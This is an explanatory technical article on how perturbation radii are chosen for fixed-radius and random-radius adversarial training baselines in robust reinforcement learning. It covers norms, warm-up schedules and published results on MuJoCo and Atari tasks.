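# Fixed-Radius and Random-Radius Adversarial Training as Baselines in Robust Reinforcement Learning

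## What a perturbation radius is and why training needs one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Agents built on neural networks can play video games and control simulated robots very well, but they are often brittle, and a small error in the observation, from a noisy sensor or deliberate tampering, can ruin their performance. Adversarial training, one of the main remedies, trains the agent against an adversary that disturbs its observations or its environment. This training needs a limit on the size of the disturbances, called the perturbation radius. The two simplest ways to set the radius are to hold it constant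 or draw it at random, and both serve as baselines for newer methods.

A few definitions come first. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one run. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's goal as the largest possible value of

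J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor below 1, and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The nominal return is what the agent collects when nothing perturbs it. Published tables usually give it as the plain total for one episode, without discounting.

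### The max-min objective

Adversarial training adds an opponent to this problem. In the general form that Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return against the attacker that hurts it most, and the attacker must stay inside an agreed set of perturbations B(η):

max over policies π of [ min over attackers ξ in B(η) of J(π, ξ) ]

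The number η is the radius of the set. When η = 0, the attacker can do nothing and training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Increasing η enlarges the set, so the worst-case return of any given policy can only fall or stay the same. Deep reinforcement learning programs only approximate the inner minimum, often with a few gradient steps, so the attacker in training is usually weaker than the one in the formula.

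*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, a formal model of attacks on observations. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The state-adversarial version adds, for each state s, a set B(s) of false states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the environment's next state depends on the true one. For example, a car with a GPS error steers by the wrong position but moves from its true one.

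Without a limit on B(s), the adversary could remove all information from the observations. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the adversary always shows the agent the wrong state. The best ordinary policy then earns nothing, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns something. They also show that an iterative calculation can find a fixed policy's return under the worst adversary. But among policies that use only the current observation, there may be none that does best in every state, so choosing a policy can mean accepting a lower return in some states for a higher one in others.

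### Norm balls and divergence balls

In most work on observation attacks, B(s) is a norm ball, the set of all points within a given distance of the true observation:

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the max-norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. The L2 norm, ordinary straight-line distance, is the usual alternative. The limit normally applies to each step separately, so an attacker can use the full radius at every step. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) adds a second limit that links the perturbations of successive steps, but a single per-step radius remains the common choice.

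Attacks on the environment's behaviour need a different kind of ball. Here the agent sees the true state, and the adversary changes the probabilities of what happens next. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Their ball contains every set of transition probabilities P with

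KL( P(·|s,a) ‖ P₀(·|s,a) ) ≤ ε for every state s and action a

where P₀ is the nominal model. Suppose an action leads to a good or a bad next state with equal probability. A KL radius of 0.02 (in natural logarithms) lets the adversary raise the chance of the bad one to about 60%. If the good state is worth 100 and the bad one 0, the expected value drops from 50 to about 40.

This setting does not require an explicit attacker. Satheesh and colleagues compute the worst case from a formula that gives extra weight to low-value next states, and the radius controls how much. A KL ball can only shift probability among outcomes that are possible under the nominal model, so the ball around a deterministic transition contains only that transition, whatever its radius.

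### A radius needs a norm and a scale

How large a perturbation a given radius allows depends on the norm and the number of dimensions in the observation. Zhang and colleagues attack Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with a 17-dimensional observation, using a max-norm radius of 0.05. An attacker that moves every coordinate by the full 0.05 shifts the observation by an L2 distance of 0.05 × √17, or about 0.206. An L2 radius of 0.05 on the same robot would allow a shift of only about 0.012 per coordinate if the attacker spread it evenly. The gap widens with dimension. Zhang and colleagues use a max-norm radius of 0.075 for both Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 observed quantities, and Humanoid, which has 376. This allows an L2 distance of up to about 0.25 on Hopper and 1.45 on Humanoid.

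Comparisons across papers can go wrong in the same way. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, whose observations also have 17 dimensions, Andam and colleagues test at a max-norm radius of 0.15, while Schott and colleagues use an L2 limit of 0.3. Although 0.15 is the smaller number, the max-norm limit allows longer perturbations, up to 0.62 in L2. The L2 limit, however, allows a single coordinate to change by 0.3, twice as much as the max-norm limit does. Neither ball therefore contains the other, and no conversion factor makes them equal.

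The mismatch can occur inside one benchmark. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for robustness tests, applies the same list of radii to every agent, but uses the max-norm for agents with discrete actions and the L2 norm for agents with continuous ones. On the game LunarLander, under the same multi-step gradient attack, the discrete-action DQN agent kept 85% of its clean score, averaged over the radii, and the continuous-action SAC agent kept 59%. These percentages measure robustness to different sets of perturbations. An L2 ball lies inside the max-norm ball of the same radius, so the SAC agent lost more while facing the smaller set.

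The scale of each coordinate matters as much as the norm. If a joint angle typically varies by 0.2 and a velocity by 5, a shift of 0.05 is a quarter of the angle's usual variation and a hundredth of the velocity's. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the max-norm to normalised observations, whose coordinates have comparable scales. For Atari games, they use a radius of 1/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Even after normalisation, the usual radius depends on the task. In their experiments with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, it ranges from 0.05 on Walker2d to 1.5 on Reacher, a simulated arm.

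### Direction, and the radius at test time

A perturbation also has a direction. Schott and colleagues write the attacked observation as the true one plus ηA, where A is a vector of length 1 giving the attack direction and η is the distance. Direction can matter more than distance. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary Hopper agent earned 3,168 with no attack, 2,915 under random perturbations and 734 under the strongest attack, with the same radius of 0.075 for all attacks. On Humanoid, random perturbations did no measurable harm (5,648, compared with 5,271 with no attack), while the strongest attack cut the return to 884.

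Geometry explains much of this. How much a small perturbation lowers the return depends on how far it moves along the direction that lowers the return fastest. A random perturbation in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given line, or 24% for 17 dimensions and 5% for 376.

In random-radius training, the attack still pushes in the most damaging direction it can find, and only the distance is random. People often confuse this with adding random noise to the observations, which makes the direction random too, so the agent trains against something closer to a faulty sensor than an adversary.

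A larger perturbation in a given direction does not always reduce reward more. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shifted the starting state of a simulated walking robot by varying amounts along one fixed direction, and the total reward jumped up and down. The minimum reward over the whole ball, however, cannot rise as the radius grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

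The training radius, which shapes what the agent learns, is chosen separately from the test radius, which limits how strong an attack on the trained agent can be. The agents in the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues were trained without any attack and then tested at radii from 0 to 0.05. Sometimes the training and test perturbations are measured in different units. Satheesh and colleagues train with a KL radius on transition probabilities and then test with noisy sensors, random actions and altered physics, and a given KL radius does not correspond to any particular level of sensor noise.

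### Why size matters more here than for images

Adversarial training came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where the radius is easier to choose. An attack on a classifier aims to change one label without anyone noticing, so the limit of what a human eye can detect is a natural cap on the radius. A wrong label also has no effect on the next image. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents that learn a model of their environment, points out that in reinforcement learning a perturbation can change the action, the states that follow and the cumulative return.

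Young and Pugeault changed the initial torso angle of a simulated walker by 0.0005 degrees, and after about 50 steps the changed and unchanged runs had visibly separated. They measure this sensitivity with the Lyapunov exponent λ, where a small gap between two trajectories grows roughly as e^(λt) after t steps. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) later found an exponent of 0.19 for an SAC agent walking a simulated humanoid. At that rate, a gap of 0.0001 reaches size 1 in about 48 steps of a 1,000-step episode. After extra training for stability, the exponent was 0.0034, and the same growth would take about 2,700 steps.

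Disturbances do not always accumulate, however. In the 2024 experiments, SAC agents on simple tasks such as balancing a pole had negative exponents, so small disturbances died out. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports a similar result for agents with an internal memory. After the memory was disturbed, their internal state mostly returned to its earlier cycle, though in two video games it took a long detour first. The disturbances in these experiments were not chosen to cause harm, so the results measure how sensitive an agent is, not what an attacker could do with a new disturbance at every step.

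For agents with discrete actions, *CROP* (2021), a method for proving robustness guarantees, computes a certified radius for each time step, below which no perturbation can change the agent's action. If the attacker's radius is below the smallest of these values along a trajectory, and the environment is deterministic, the return does not change. As the attacker's radius grows past that value, more steps become vulnerable, and the attacker can force a wider range of wrong actions at each of them. Doubling the radius may therefore have no effect on the return or a large one, depending on the initial radius.

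This makes it easy to choose a bad radius for training. If the perturbations are too weak, the agent learns little new. Schott and colleagues distinguish two ways perturbations can be too strong. The task may become unsolvable, so that even the best policy for those conditions fails, or a good policy may exist but the agent fails so consistently that it never collects the rewards it would need to learn that policy.

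The experiments by Zhang and colleagues look more like a case of lost feedback. When they trained a Hopper agent under attack at every step, with a radius of 0.075, its nominal return ended at 6, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training. But an agent trained with a penalty for changing its actions inside the same ball reached 3,704, and still earned 1,224 under the strongest attack they tried, so the task was evidently still solvable at that radius. The experiment did not isolate the cause of the collapse, and factors other than the radius may have contributed.

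Practitioners have to choose a radius without knowing in advance which values make the perturbations too weak or too strong, and the two baselines use simple rules to set it. Fixed-radius training keeps the radius constant, apart from any warm-up. Random-radius training draws it from a fixed distribution, usually uniform from zero to a maximum radius, regardless of the agent's state or progress.

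## Setting up the fixed-radius baseline

A constant radius matches the usual way of stating a threat, as an upper limit on the size of the perturbation. If a position sensor is never wrong by more than two centimetres, two centimetres is the obvious radius, and an agent that performs well under every perturbation in that ball is prepared for the whole threat. Zhang and colleagues use bounded sensor error as their example when they define the set of false states.

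A single radius also suits mathematical guarantees. Certification tools take a neural network, an observation and a radius, and compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every observation in the ball. Zhang and colleagues used these bounds to train SA-DQN, a game-playing agent, with a penalty that applies if its preferred action can change inside the ball. With a radius of 1/255, the largest the certificates cover, the tools certified every action in the Atari games Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

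Guarantees about the return are harder to get. Andam and colleagues, correcting a constant in an earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues, show that

J(π) − J(π under the worst attack) ≤ [ 2R / (1 − γ)² ] × D

where R is the largest reward in absolute value and D is the average, over the states the agent visits, of the largest change in its action probabilities inside the ball (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). With γ = 0.99, the factor is 20,000R. Two policies can never differ by more than 200R in return, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.01. It is a good reason to penalise changes of action, but it rarely guarantees a useful return.

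The third reason for the convention is that once several papers have reported results at the same radii, anyone who picks different ones has to rerun all the earlier methods to compare results. Andam and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the standard values.

### The standard radii

Most of the standard radii go back at least to the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Those experiments did not include HalfCheetah, for which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) use 0.15 in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They describe their radii as common in earlier work. All the values below are max-norm limits on normalised observations or, for Atari, on pixel values.

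| Task | Standard radius | Where the value appears |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Hopper | 0.075 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | Andam and colleagues |
| Ant | 0.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Reacher | 1.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Atari (Pong, Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner) | 1/255 | Zhang and colleagues |

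Zhang and colleagues describe the allowed observations as task-specific neighbours of the true one, but give no reason for the individual radii. In the DDPG experiments, the radius is measured in standard deviations of each coordinate under an ordinary agent. The Walker2d radius therefore allows an error of 0.05 standard deviations, while the Reacher radius allows 1.5, which is hard to justify as a small sensor error. On Atari, 1/255 is one brightness level, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record.

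The radii may have been chosen because they separate good methods from bad ones, since a radius at which every agent withstands the attack, or every agent fails, would make a poor benchmark. On InvertedPendulum, the strongest attack at 0.3 cut the ordinary agent's return from 1,000 to 92, while one of the regularised agents kept all 1,000. This explanation is a guess from the results, but it would account for why the radii differ so much between tasks. In any case, readers should not treat them as estimates of real sensor error. Someone with a real system should derive a radius from its sensors and use the standard one only to compare with published work.

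### Building one run

At each attacked step, the training program searches for a harmful perturbation within the radius and gives the agent the perturbed observation. The learning algorithm then has to store this observation rather than the original, because the agent used it to choose its action.

Most experimenters set the training radius equal to the test radius, but the code may use a different one, so it helps to check. Andam and colleagues found that the original code for WocaR-RL, a method that estimates an agent's worst-case return, used a radius of 0.01 on every task to compute which actions an attacker could cause, although the standard HalfCheetah radius is 15 times as large.

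Normalisation can also change the physical size of the radius unnoticed. If the program keeps updating each coordinate's mean and spread during training, the physical size of 0.075 normalised units changes too. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their DDPG experiments by computing the standard deviations once, from an ordinary agent. The code library by Andam and colleagues keeps running statistics and saves them with the trained agent. Two agents that visit different states will then have different statistics, so the same test radius allows a larger physical perturbation against one than against the other. A comparison should use the same scaling factors for all agents, or at least report the factors used for each.

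The share of training steps to attack is chosen separately from the radius. Zhang and colleagues attacked either half or all of the steps. Attacking half of them halves the average perturbation but leaves the largest one unchanged, so "trained at 0.075" doesn't fully describe a run. How the clean half is picked also matters. Picking whole episodes regularly gives the agent a full episode without an attack, so it can keep practising the original task, whereas picking single steps at random almost never does.

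### Warming up

Many fixed-radius runs start with a warm-up, in which the radius rises from zero to its final value. With a final radius ε, T training steps in total and a warm-up that takes up a fraction w of them, the usual linear schedule is

εₜ = ε × min(1, t / (wT))

and the average radius over the whole run is ε(1 − w/2). Zhang and colleagues used such schedules for all their regularised agents, in two cases after a period with no penalty at all.

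| Agent | No penalty | Radius rising | Full radius | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | none | first 75% of training | last 25% | 0.63ε |
| SA-DDPG | first 1 million steps | next 0.5 million | last 0.5 million | 0.38ε |
| SA-DQN | first 1.5 million steps | next 4 million | last 0.5 million | 0.42ε |

These agents spent 8% to 25% of their training at the radius the paper reports for them. For them, the radius only set the size of the ball in the penalty, and they still acted on true observations during training.

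In a 2026 paper on adversarial importance sampling, Andam and colleagues re-implemented SA-ATLA, a method that trains an agent and an adversary in turn. The adversary sees the true state, gives the agent a false one, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Andam and colleagues always trained the adversary at the full radius, but the agent collected its own experience at a radius that rose from zero over the first 75% of training. One variant of the adversary outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate, and the program scales the attack by multiplying these numbers by the current radius.

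With this arrangement, the adversary does not have to adjust to a new limit every time the radius grows. But the most damaging direction at the full radius may not be the most damaging one at a fifth of it. Andam and colleagues write that the schedule is important for the agent to converge and that the original SA-ATLA code had none. They report no run without the schedule, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

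A warm-up can also hide a broken attack. One of the search methods that Zhang and colleagues use starts at the true observation, where the gradient of its objective is zero, so it needs added noise to move. Andam and colleagues found that the original code multiplied this noise by the step size one extra time. Because the step size is proportional to the radius, the search hardly moved early in the warm-up. Most later codebases inherited the error. A simple safeguard is to log how far the perturbations move the observation and how much they change the agent's action.

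### The 2020 results

Zhang and colleagues compared their regularised agents with "naive adversarial training", their term for training an ordinary algorithm on observations attacked at a fixed radius. The table gives the returns for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Half the steps attacked | All steps attacked | Regularised (SA-PPO) |
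|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The adversarially trained agents lost nearly all their nominal return and did worse under attack than agents with no defence. The results for DDPG were less extreme. When every training step was attacked, nominal return fell from 3,302 to 973 on Hopper and from 1,870 to 462 on Walker2d, but stayed at 1,000 on InvertedPendulum. Across five tasks and both shares of attacked steps, the adversarially trained agent did worse under attack than the ordinary one in seven of ten cases and only slightly better in the other three. On Atari, a DQN agent trained with half its frames attacked scored 10 in Pong instead of 21, and under attack it still fell to −21, the lowest possible score.

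These discouraging numbers come from a poor version of fixed-radius adversarial training. The attack used in PPO training searched for observations that the agent's value network rates as bad, rather than ones that make the agent act badly in its true state. Zhang and colleagues point out this mismatch themselves, and the attack barely affected ordinary agents on Walker2d (4,589, compared with 4,620 without it). The agents therefore trained with large perturbations in mostly unhelpful directions. The paper describes warm-ups only for the regularised agents, and its main PPO settings came from ordinary training. Each PPO figure also comes from a single trained agent tested over 50 episodes, whereas the DDPG figures are for the median agent of 11.

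Later methods, such as SA-ATLA, replaced the training attack with an adversary that learns. In PA-ATLA, a successor, the adversary chooses a harmful action, and the method then computes a perturbation that pushes the agent towards it. Andam and colleagues trained agents with both methods, using warm-ups and a search over learning rates and other settings, and tested each agent against more than 2,000 learned attackers. The table shows the return without an attack and the lowest return under any of these attackers.

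| Task | SA-ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,401 / 343 | 4,294 / 1,934 |
| Hopper | 3,261 / 869 | 3,106 / 615 |
| Walker2d | 6,132 / 222 | 5,781 / 1,624 |

Nominal return no longer collapses, partly because the selection procedure discarded agents with poor clean performance before the attacks began. The learned adversary, the warm-up and the search over settings all changed at once, so these results do not show which helped most. Robustness remained weak, particularly for SA-ATLA. The attacked returns are not comparable with those from 2020 because the 2026 test was much harder.

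### How to recognise a poor radius

An agent may lose some nominal return in exchange for robustness. On Hopper, Advis, the new method by Andam and colleagues, had a lower nominal return than a regularised agent of the SA-PPO type (2,600 compared with 3,555) but a higher worst return under attack (1,569 compared with 1,129). The 2020 agents lost nominal return and gained nothing under attack, which suggests that the radius, or something else in the training, is wrong.

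A warm-up makes unstable training easier to diagnose, because the step at which training collapses corresponds to a known radius. Suppose a Hopper run of 2 million steps raises the radius linearly to 0.075 over the first 1.5 million, and the return drops sharply at step 900,000. The radius at that point is 0.045, so a final radius of 0.04 is a sensible next try. If several runs with different seeds collapse at about the same radius, the radius is the likely cause. If they collapse at very different times, or only some collapse, the learning rate could also be the cause.

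An agent can also perform well at its training radius and fail just above it, which a test at that radius alone would miss. Andam and colleagues tested their Walker2d agents beyond the standard radius of 0.05. Under one type of learned attack, the return of Advis fell from 3,190 at 0.05 to 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1. On Hopper, its return fell from 1,613 at 0.075 to 1,116 at 0.1.

Sun and Zheng (2024) tested much larger jumps in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They compared an ordinary DQN agent, SA-DQN and the DQN version of WocaR-RL with their own agents, which infer the possible true states from past observations or clean up the image with a diffusion model (a neural network trained to remove noise). The tasks were Pong, Freeway and a grid world in which the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. Each score below is an average over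 ten episodes, and every row except the first uses a learned attack.

| Task and test radius | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | WocaR-DQN | Sun and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, no attack | 157 | 21 | −63 | 163 |
| Grid world, 0.1 | −11 | −98 | −100 | 172 |
| Grid world, 0.5 | −36 | −68 | −63 | 177 |
| Pong, 1/255 | −18 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Pong, 3/255 | −19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Pong, 15/255 | −21 | −20 | −21 | 19 |
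| Freeway, 1/255 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 29 |
| Freeway, 3/255 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 28 |
| Freeway, 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 29 |

In Pong, both regularised agents were almost perfect at 3/255 and lost nearly every point at 15/255. Sun and Zheng write that a policy trained at 1/255 is ineffective against larger radii, but the Pong scores at 3/255 suggest that this claim is too strong. They propose two causes for the failure at 15/255: the certified limits become too loose to be useful, and the penalty encourages the same action across a ball that is too large. An agent trained at 15/255 would still have both problems, so raising the training radius may not be enough. Sun and Zheng's own Atari agents were trained at 1/255 but remained robust because the diffusion model removed most of the perturbation before the agent acted.

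In the grid world, both regularised agents did badly under attack even at the smaller radius. Sun and Zheng suspect that this is because most perturbed observations there are themselves valid positions. Unlike a perturbed Pong image, which just looks noisy, a perturbed grid position looks like a different place, where a different action may be right. Even without an attack, both agents did worse than the ordinary one. Sun and Zheng suggest that this is because the agents choose actions from true states in training but from perturbed ones in testing, and because the limits on the network's output are only approximate. The first cause can hardly explain these scores, since without an attack the agents see true states in testing too.

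WocaR-DQN's Freeway score of 22 at 15/255, which is higher than its score at 3/255, is misleading. Sun and Zheng found that the agent always moved forward, which earns about 21 points whatever it observes. Because the agent ignored its observations, attacking them could not lower its score. A score that stays flat as the test radius grows is a reason to check whether the agent's actions still depend on what it sees.

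### Training a grid of radii

A single run at the standard radius is therefore a weak baseline. The threat model sets the test radius, but the best training radius may be smaller, if the full radius destroys the learning signal, or larger, if the agent needs some margin. If an adaptive method, which adjusts its radius during training, beats one fixed-radius agent, the reason may only be that the fixed radius was badly chosen. Even careful studies do not rule this out. Andam and colleagues searched over learning rates, exploration settings and the design of the adversary for SA-ATLA, but always ended training at the test radius.

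The fair baseline is a grid of fixed-radius agents that differ only in radius. They should all have the same number of training steps, share of attacked steps and warm-up fraction, with several seeds per radius. For Hopper, training radii of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.075 and 0.1 would cover the range from about a quarter of the standard value of 0.075 to a third above it. If the agents at one end of the grid do best, the grid is too narrow and needs another value beyond that end.

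Training the grid takes less compute than testing it. In the timings by Andam and colleagues, one SA-ATLA run on HalfCheetah took about 2.5 hours, so five radii with three seeds each would take about 38 hours in sequence. Their full set of learned attackers took roughly 1,400 CPU-hours per method on each task. To keep this manageable, they first tested candidate agents against 20 randomly chosen attackers and ran the full test only on those that passed. The same approach works for a grid of radii, as long as the attackers used to pick the radius differ from those in the final test.

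The results should include every agent in the grid, not just the selected one. Schott and colleagues found that constant-radius agents on HalfCheetah specialise in their training radius, so a different agent may perform best at each test radius. Taking the best fixed-radius result at each test radius gives a demanding standard that no single agent in the grid might meet. If none does, an adaptive agent that matches the standard at every test radius has done something no constant radius in the grid could. If the adaptive agent beats only the selected agent, the claim should be only that it outperformed one reasonably chosen constant radius.

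## Setting up the random-radius baseline

A grid of fixed-radius agents covers a range of radii by training one agent for each. Random-radius training tries to cover the range with a single agent, by drawing the radius from a distribution p that stays the same throughout training. Write J(π, η) for the return of policy π under the worst attack of radius η. The two baselines then have different objectives:

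Fixed radius: max over π of J(π, ε)

Random radius: max over π of E[ J(π, η) ], with η drawn from p

An agent's robustness profile is its return plotted against the test radius. If the radius is drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum M, the random-radius objective is the average height of that profile over this range. Satheesh and colleagues start from a similar average to derive their adaptive method, then narrow the distribution to a single radius that changes during training.

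In theory, the fixed-radius objective already covers smaller radii, because an agent's worst-case return can't be lower at 0.1 than at 0.3. But the objective doesn't increase when the agent does better against weaker attacks. Attacks in training also tend to perturb the observation by the full radius. With the attacks of Schott and colleagues, an agent trained at 0.3 sees perturbations of length 0.3, never 0.1. Averaging over radii trains the agent on every radius in the range, and a failure at any of them lowers the objective in proportion to how often that radius is sampled.

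An agent can still have a high average return and fail at some radii. Suppose M is 0.3, and one agent earns 5,000 at every radius up to 0.24 and nothing above it, while another earns 3,800 at every radius. Their averages are 4,000 and 3,800, so the first agent scores higher under the random-radius objective, even though an attacker with a radius of 0.25 can reduce its return to zero.

A high average does guarantee something at smaller radii. If m is the average return over a uniform draw and J₀ the nominal return, then for any fraction q below 1

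J(π, qM) ≥ (m − qJ₀) / (1 − q)

because the return is at most J₀ over the first part of the range and at most J(π, qM) over the rest. For the first agent, the bound promises at least 3,000 at half the maximum radius and nothing at four-fifths of it. It also assumes the true worst attack at every radius, which training only approximates.

### The cost of not knowing the radius

The agent normally can't observe which radius the program has drawn, so one policy has to handle all of them. For example, suppose a walking robot has two gaits. The fast gait earns 5,000 without an attack, and its return falls linearly to zero at a radius of 0.3. The careful gait earns 3,000 at every radius. An agent that could observe the radius would use the fast gait below 0.12 and the careful gait above it, averaging 3,400. An agent that has to use one gait throughout would choose the careful one, which averages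 3,000, over the fast one, which averages 2,500. Compared with the agent that observes the radius, it earns 400 less on average and 2,000 less when there is no attack.

Contextual reinforcement learning studies formal versions of this problem, in which a hidden setting (the context) differs between episodes. *Contextualize Me* (2022) proves that if two contexts share no optimal policy, no policy based only on the state can be optimal in both, unless the observations reveal the context.

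The agent loses more performance when the contexts are further apart. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) analyses an agent whose goal location depends on the context. If the goals are far apart, an agent that doesn't know the context has to visit them one after another, and its performance is inversely proportional to the number of contexts. If the goal regions overlap, it can head for the shared area and loses little, however many contexts there are. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with the worst losses where the same action has opposite effects in different contexts.

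Neighbouring radii probably call for similar behaviour, so training over a narrow range should reduce performance only slightly. A radius of zero and a large maximum may call for different behaviour, because the agent should trust its sensors fully at zero and hardly at all at the maximum. But these results concern goals and physics rather than attacks, so they don't show how much performance drops for any particular range of radii.

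### Domain randomisation as the source

The averaging comes from domain randomisation, a method for training robots in simulation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, so that real images might look like just another variation (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

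Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did the same with physics. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including the mass of each link in the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Training maximised the expected return averaged over the drawn parameters. On the real arm, a simple network trained this way succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, while the same kind of network trained without randomisation failed in all 10. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a 2021 review, calls the approach static domain randomisation when the parameter distribution stays fixed during training.

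Like ordinary domain randomisation, random-radius training averages over a fixed distribution, but it adds an adversary that searches for the physics that would hurt the agent most.

Averaging is also harder to justify against an attacker. A real robot has one set of masses and frictions, and engineers who don't know the exact values can reasonably prepare for a range of them. But an attacker can choose the radius and has no reason to use less than the largest available. The averaged objective therefore describes sensor faults of varying severity better than it describes a deliberate attack.

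The shared history can make result tables misleading. Satheesh and colleagues label their random-radius baseline "Domain Randomization" and cite Tobin and colleagues for it, but the baseline draws a random KL radius and does not change the simulator's physics. One of their tests multiplies each physical parameter by a random factor, between 0.5 and 1.5 at the hardest setting. Domain randomisation in the usual sense could have trained an agent on these changes. A weak score for this baseline is therefore little evidence of how well training on random physics would have worked.

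### Choosing the maximum radius

Setting M to the largest test radius gives the agent little practice near the top of the range. If that radius is 0.2, only one draw in ten is above 0.18. Raising M to 0.3 puts a third of the draws above 0.2. But if the agent can't learn anything useful above 0.2, an M of 0.5 wastes 60% of the draws. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) describes the same tradeoff for physics parameters, where the range should be wide enough to include the real robot's values but narrow enough for a network of limited size to learn.

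Schott and colleagues searched over a grid of maximum radii for their random-radius baseline, while Satheesh and colleagues set the maximum KL radius to 1 in all their experiments. A KL radius of 1 is very large for some transitions. If an action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, a radius of 0.69 lets the adversary make the bad state certain. About 31% of uniform draws between 0 and 1 exceed that value, and they all have the same effect on this transition.

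Random-radius training with a single untuned maximum is as weak a baseline as training at a single fixed radius. If the fixed-radius baseline uses a grid of five radii, the random-radius baseline should use a grid of five maxima, including some above the largest test radius.

### The shape of the distribution

Reinforcement learning usually draws the radius from a uniform distribution, but random radii appeared earlier in image classification. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that ImageNet classifiers trained at one fixed radius became robust only to that radius, and they recommended drawing a radius independently for each training image. Their best results came from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels and a cut-off at 16, which makes small perturbations the most common. They also left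 half of each batch clean and gave the attacked images less weight, so the attacked images made up only 23% of the total weight in the loss.

The table compares several shapes with the same maximum radius of 0.3. In the second row, u is a uniform draw from 0 to 1.

| Distribution | Mean radius | Draws above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Weighted towards large radii (0.3 × √u) | 0.20 | 56% |
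| Half zeros, half uniform | 0.075 | 17% |
| Truncated normal, shaped as in Kurakin and colleagues | 0.11 | 14% |
| Logarithmic from 0.003 to 0.3 | 0.064 | 9% |

Weighting the distribution towards large radii brings the average closer to the worst case but risks losing the learning signal. Setting the radius to zero in some episodes protects nominal return by including clean episodes, which a continuous uniform draw almost never produces. In the two-gait example, the fast gait becomes the better choice when more than a fifth of episodes are clean. These distributions also have different means, so a comparison between them varies the average radius as well as the spread.

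Logarithmic draws suit parameters that vary by large factors. Peng and colleagues used them for masses, friction, damping and controller gains. Their joint damping ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the default. A uniform draw over that range would have put 96% of values above the default, compared with 65% for a logarithmic draw. For radii, a logarithmic draw produces weak attacks more often than a uniform draw does, and it needs a lower limit above zero.

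Whether a draw is uniform also depends on how the experimenter measures the radius. For small KL radii, the largest possible change in a probability grows with the square root of the radius. In the coin-flip case, a radius of 0.02 allows a shift of 10 percentage points and a radius of 0.005 allows 5. A uniform draw between 0 and 0.02 therefore allows a shift of more than 5 points three-quarters of the time.

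The classifier of Kurakin and colleagues also shows a limit of any distribution of radii, which is that training can cover the perturbation sizes well but miss the directions a stronger attack could find. Under the kind of one-step attack used in training, the classifier's accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 74.5% at radii of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, while an ordinary classifier scored between 27% and 31%. But under an attack that refined the perturbation over many small steps, its accuracy was 29% at radius 2 and 1.5% at radius 16.

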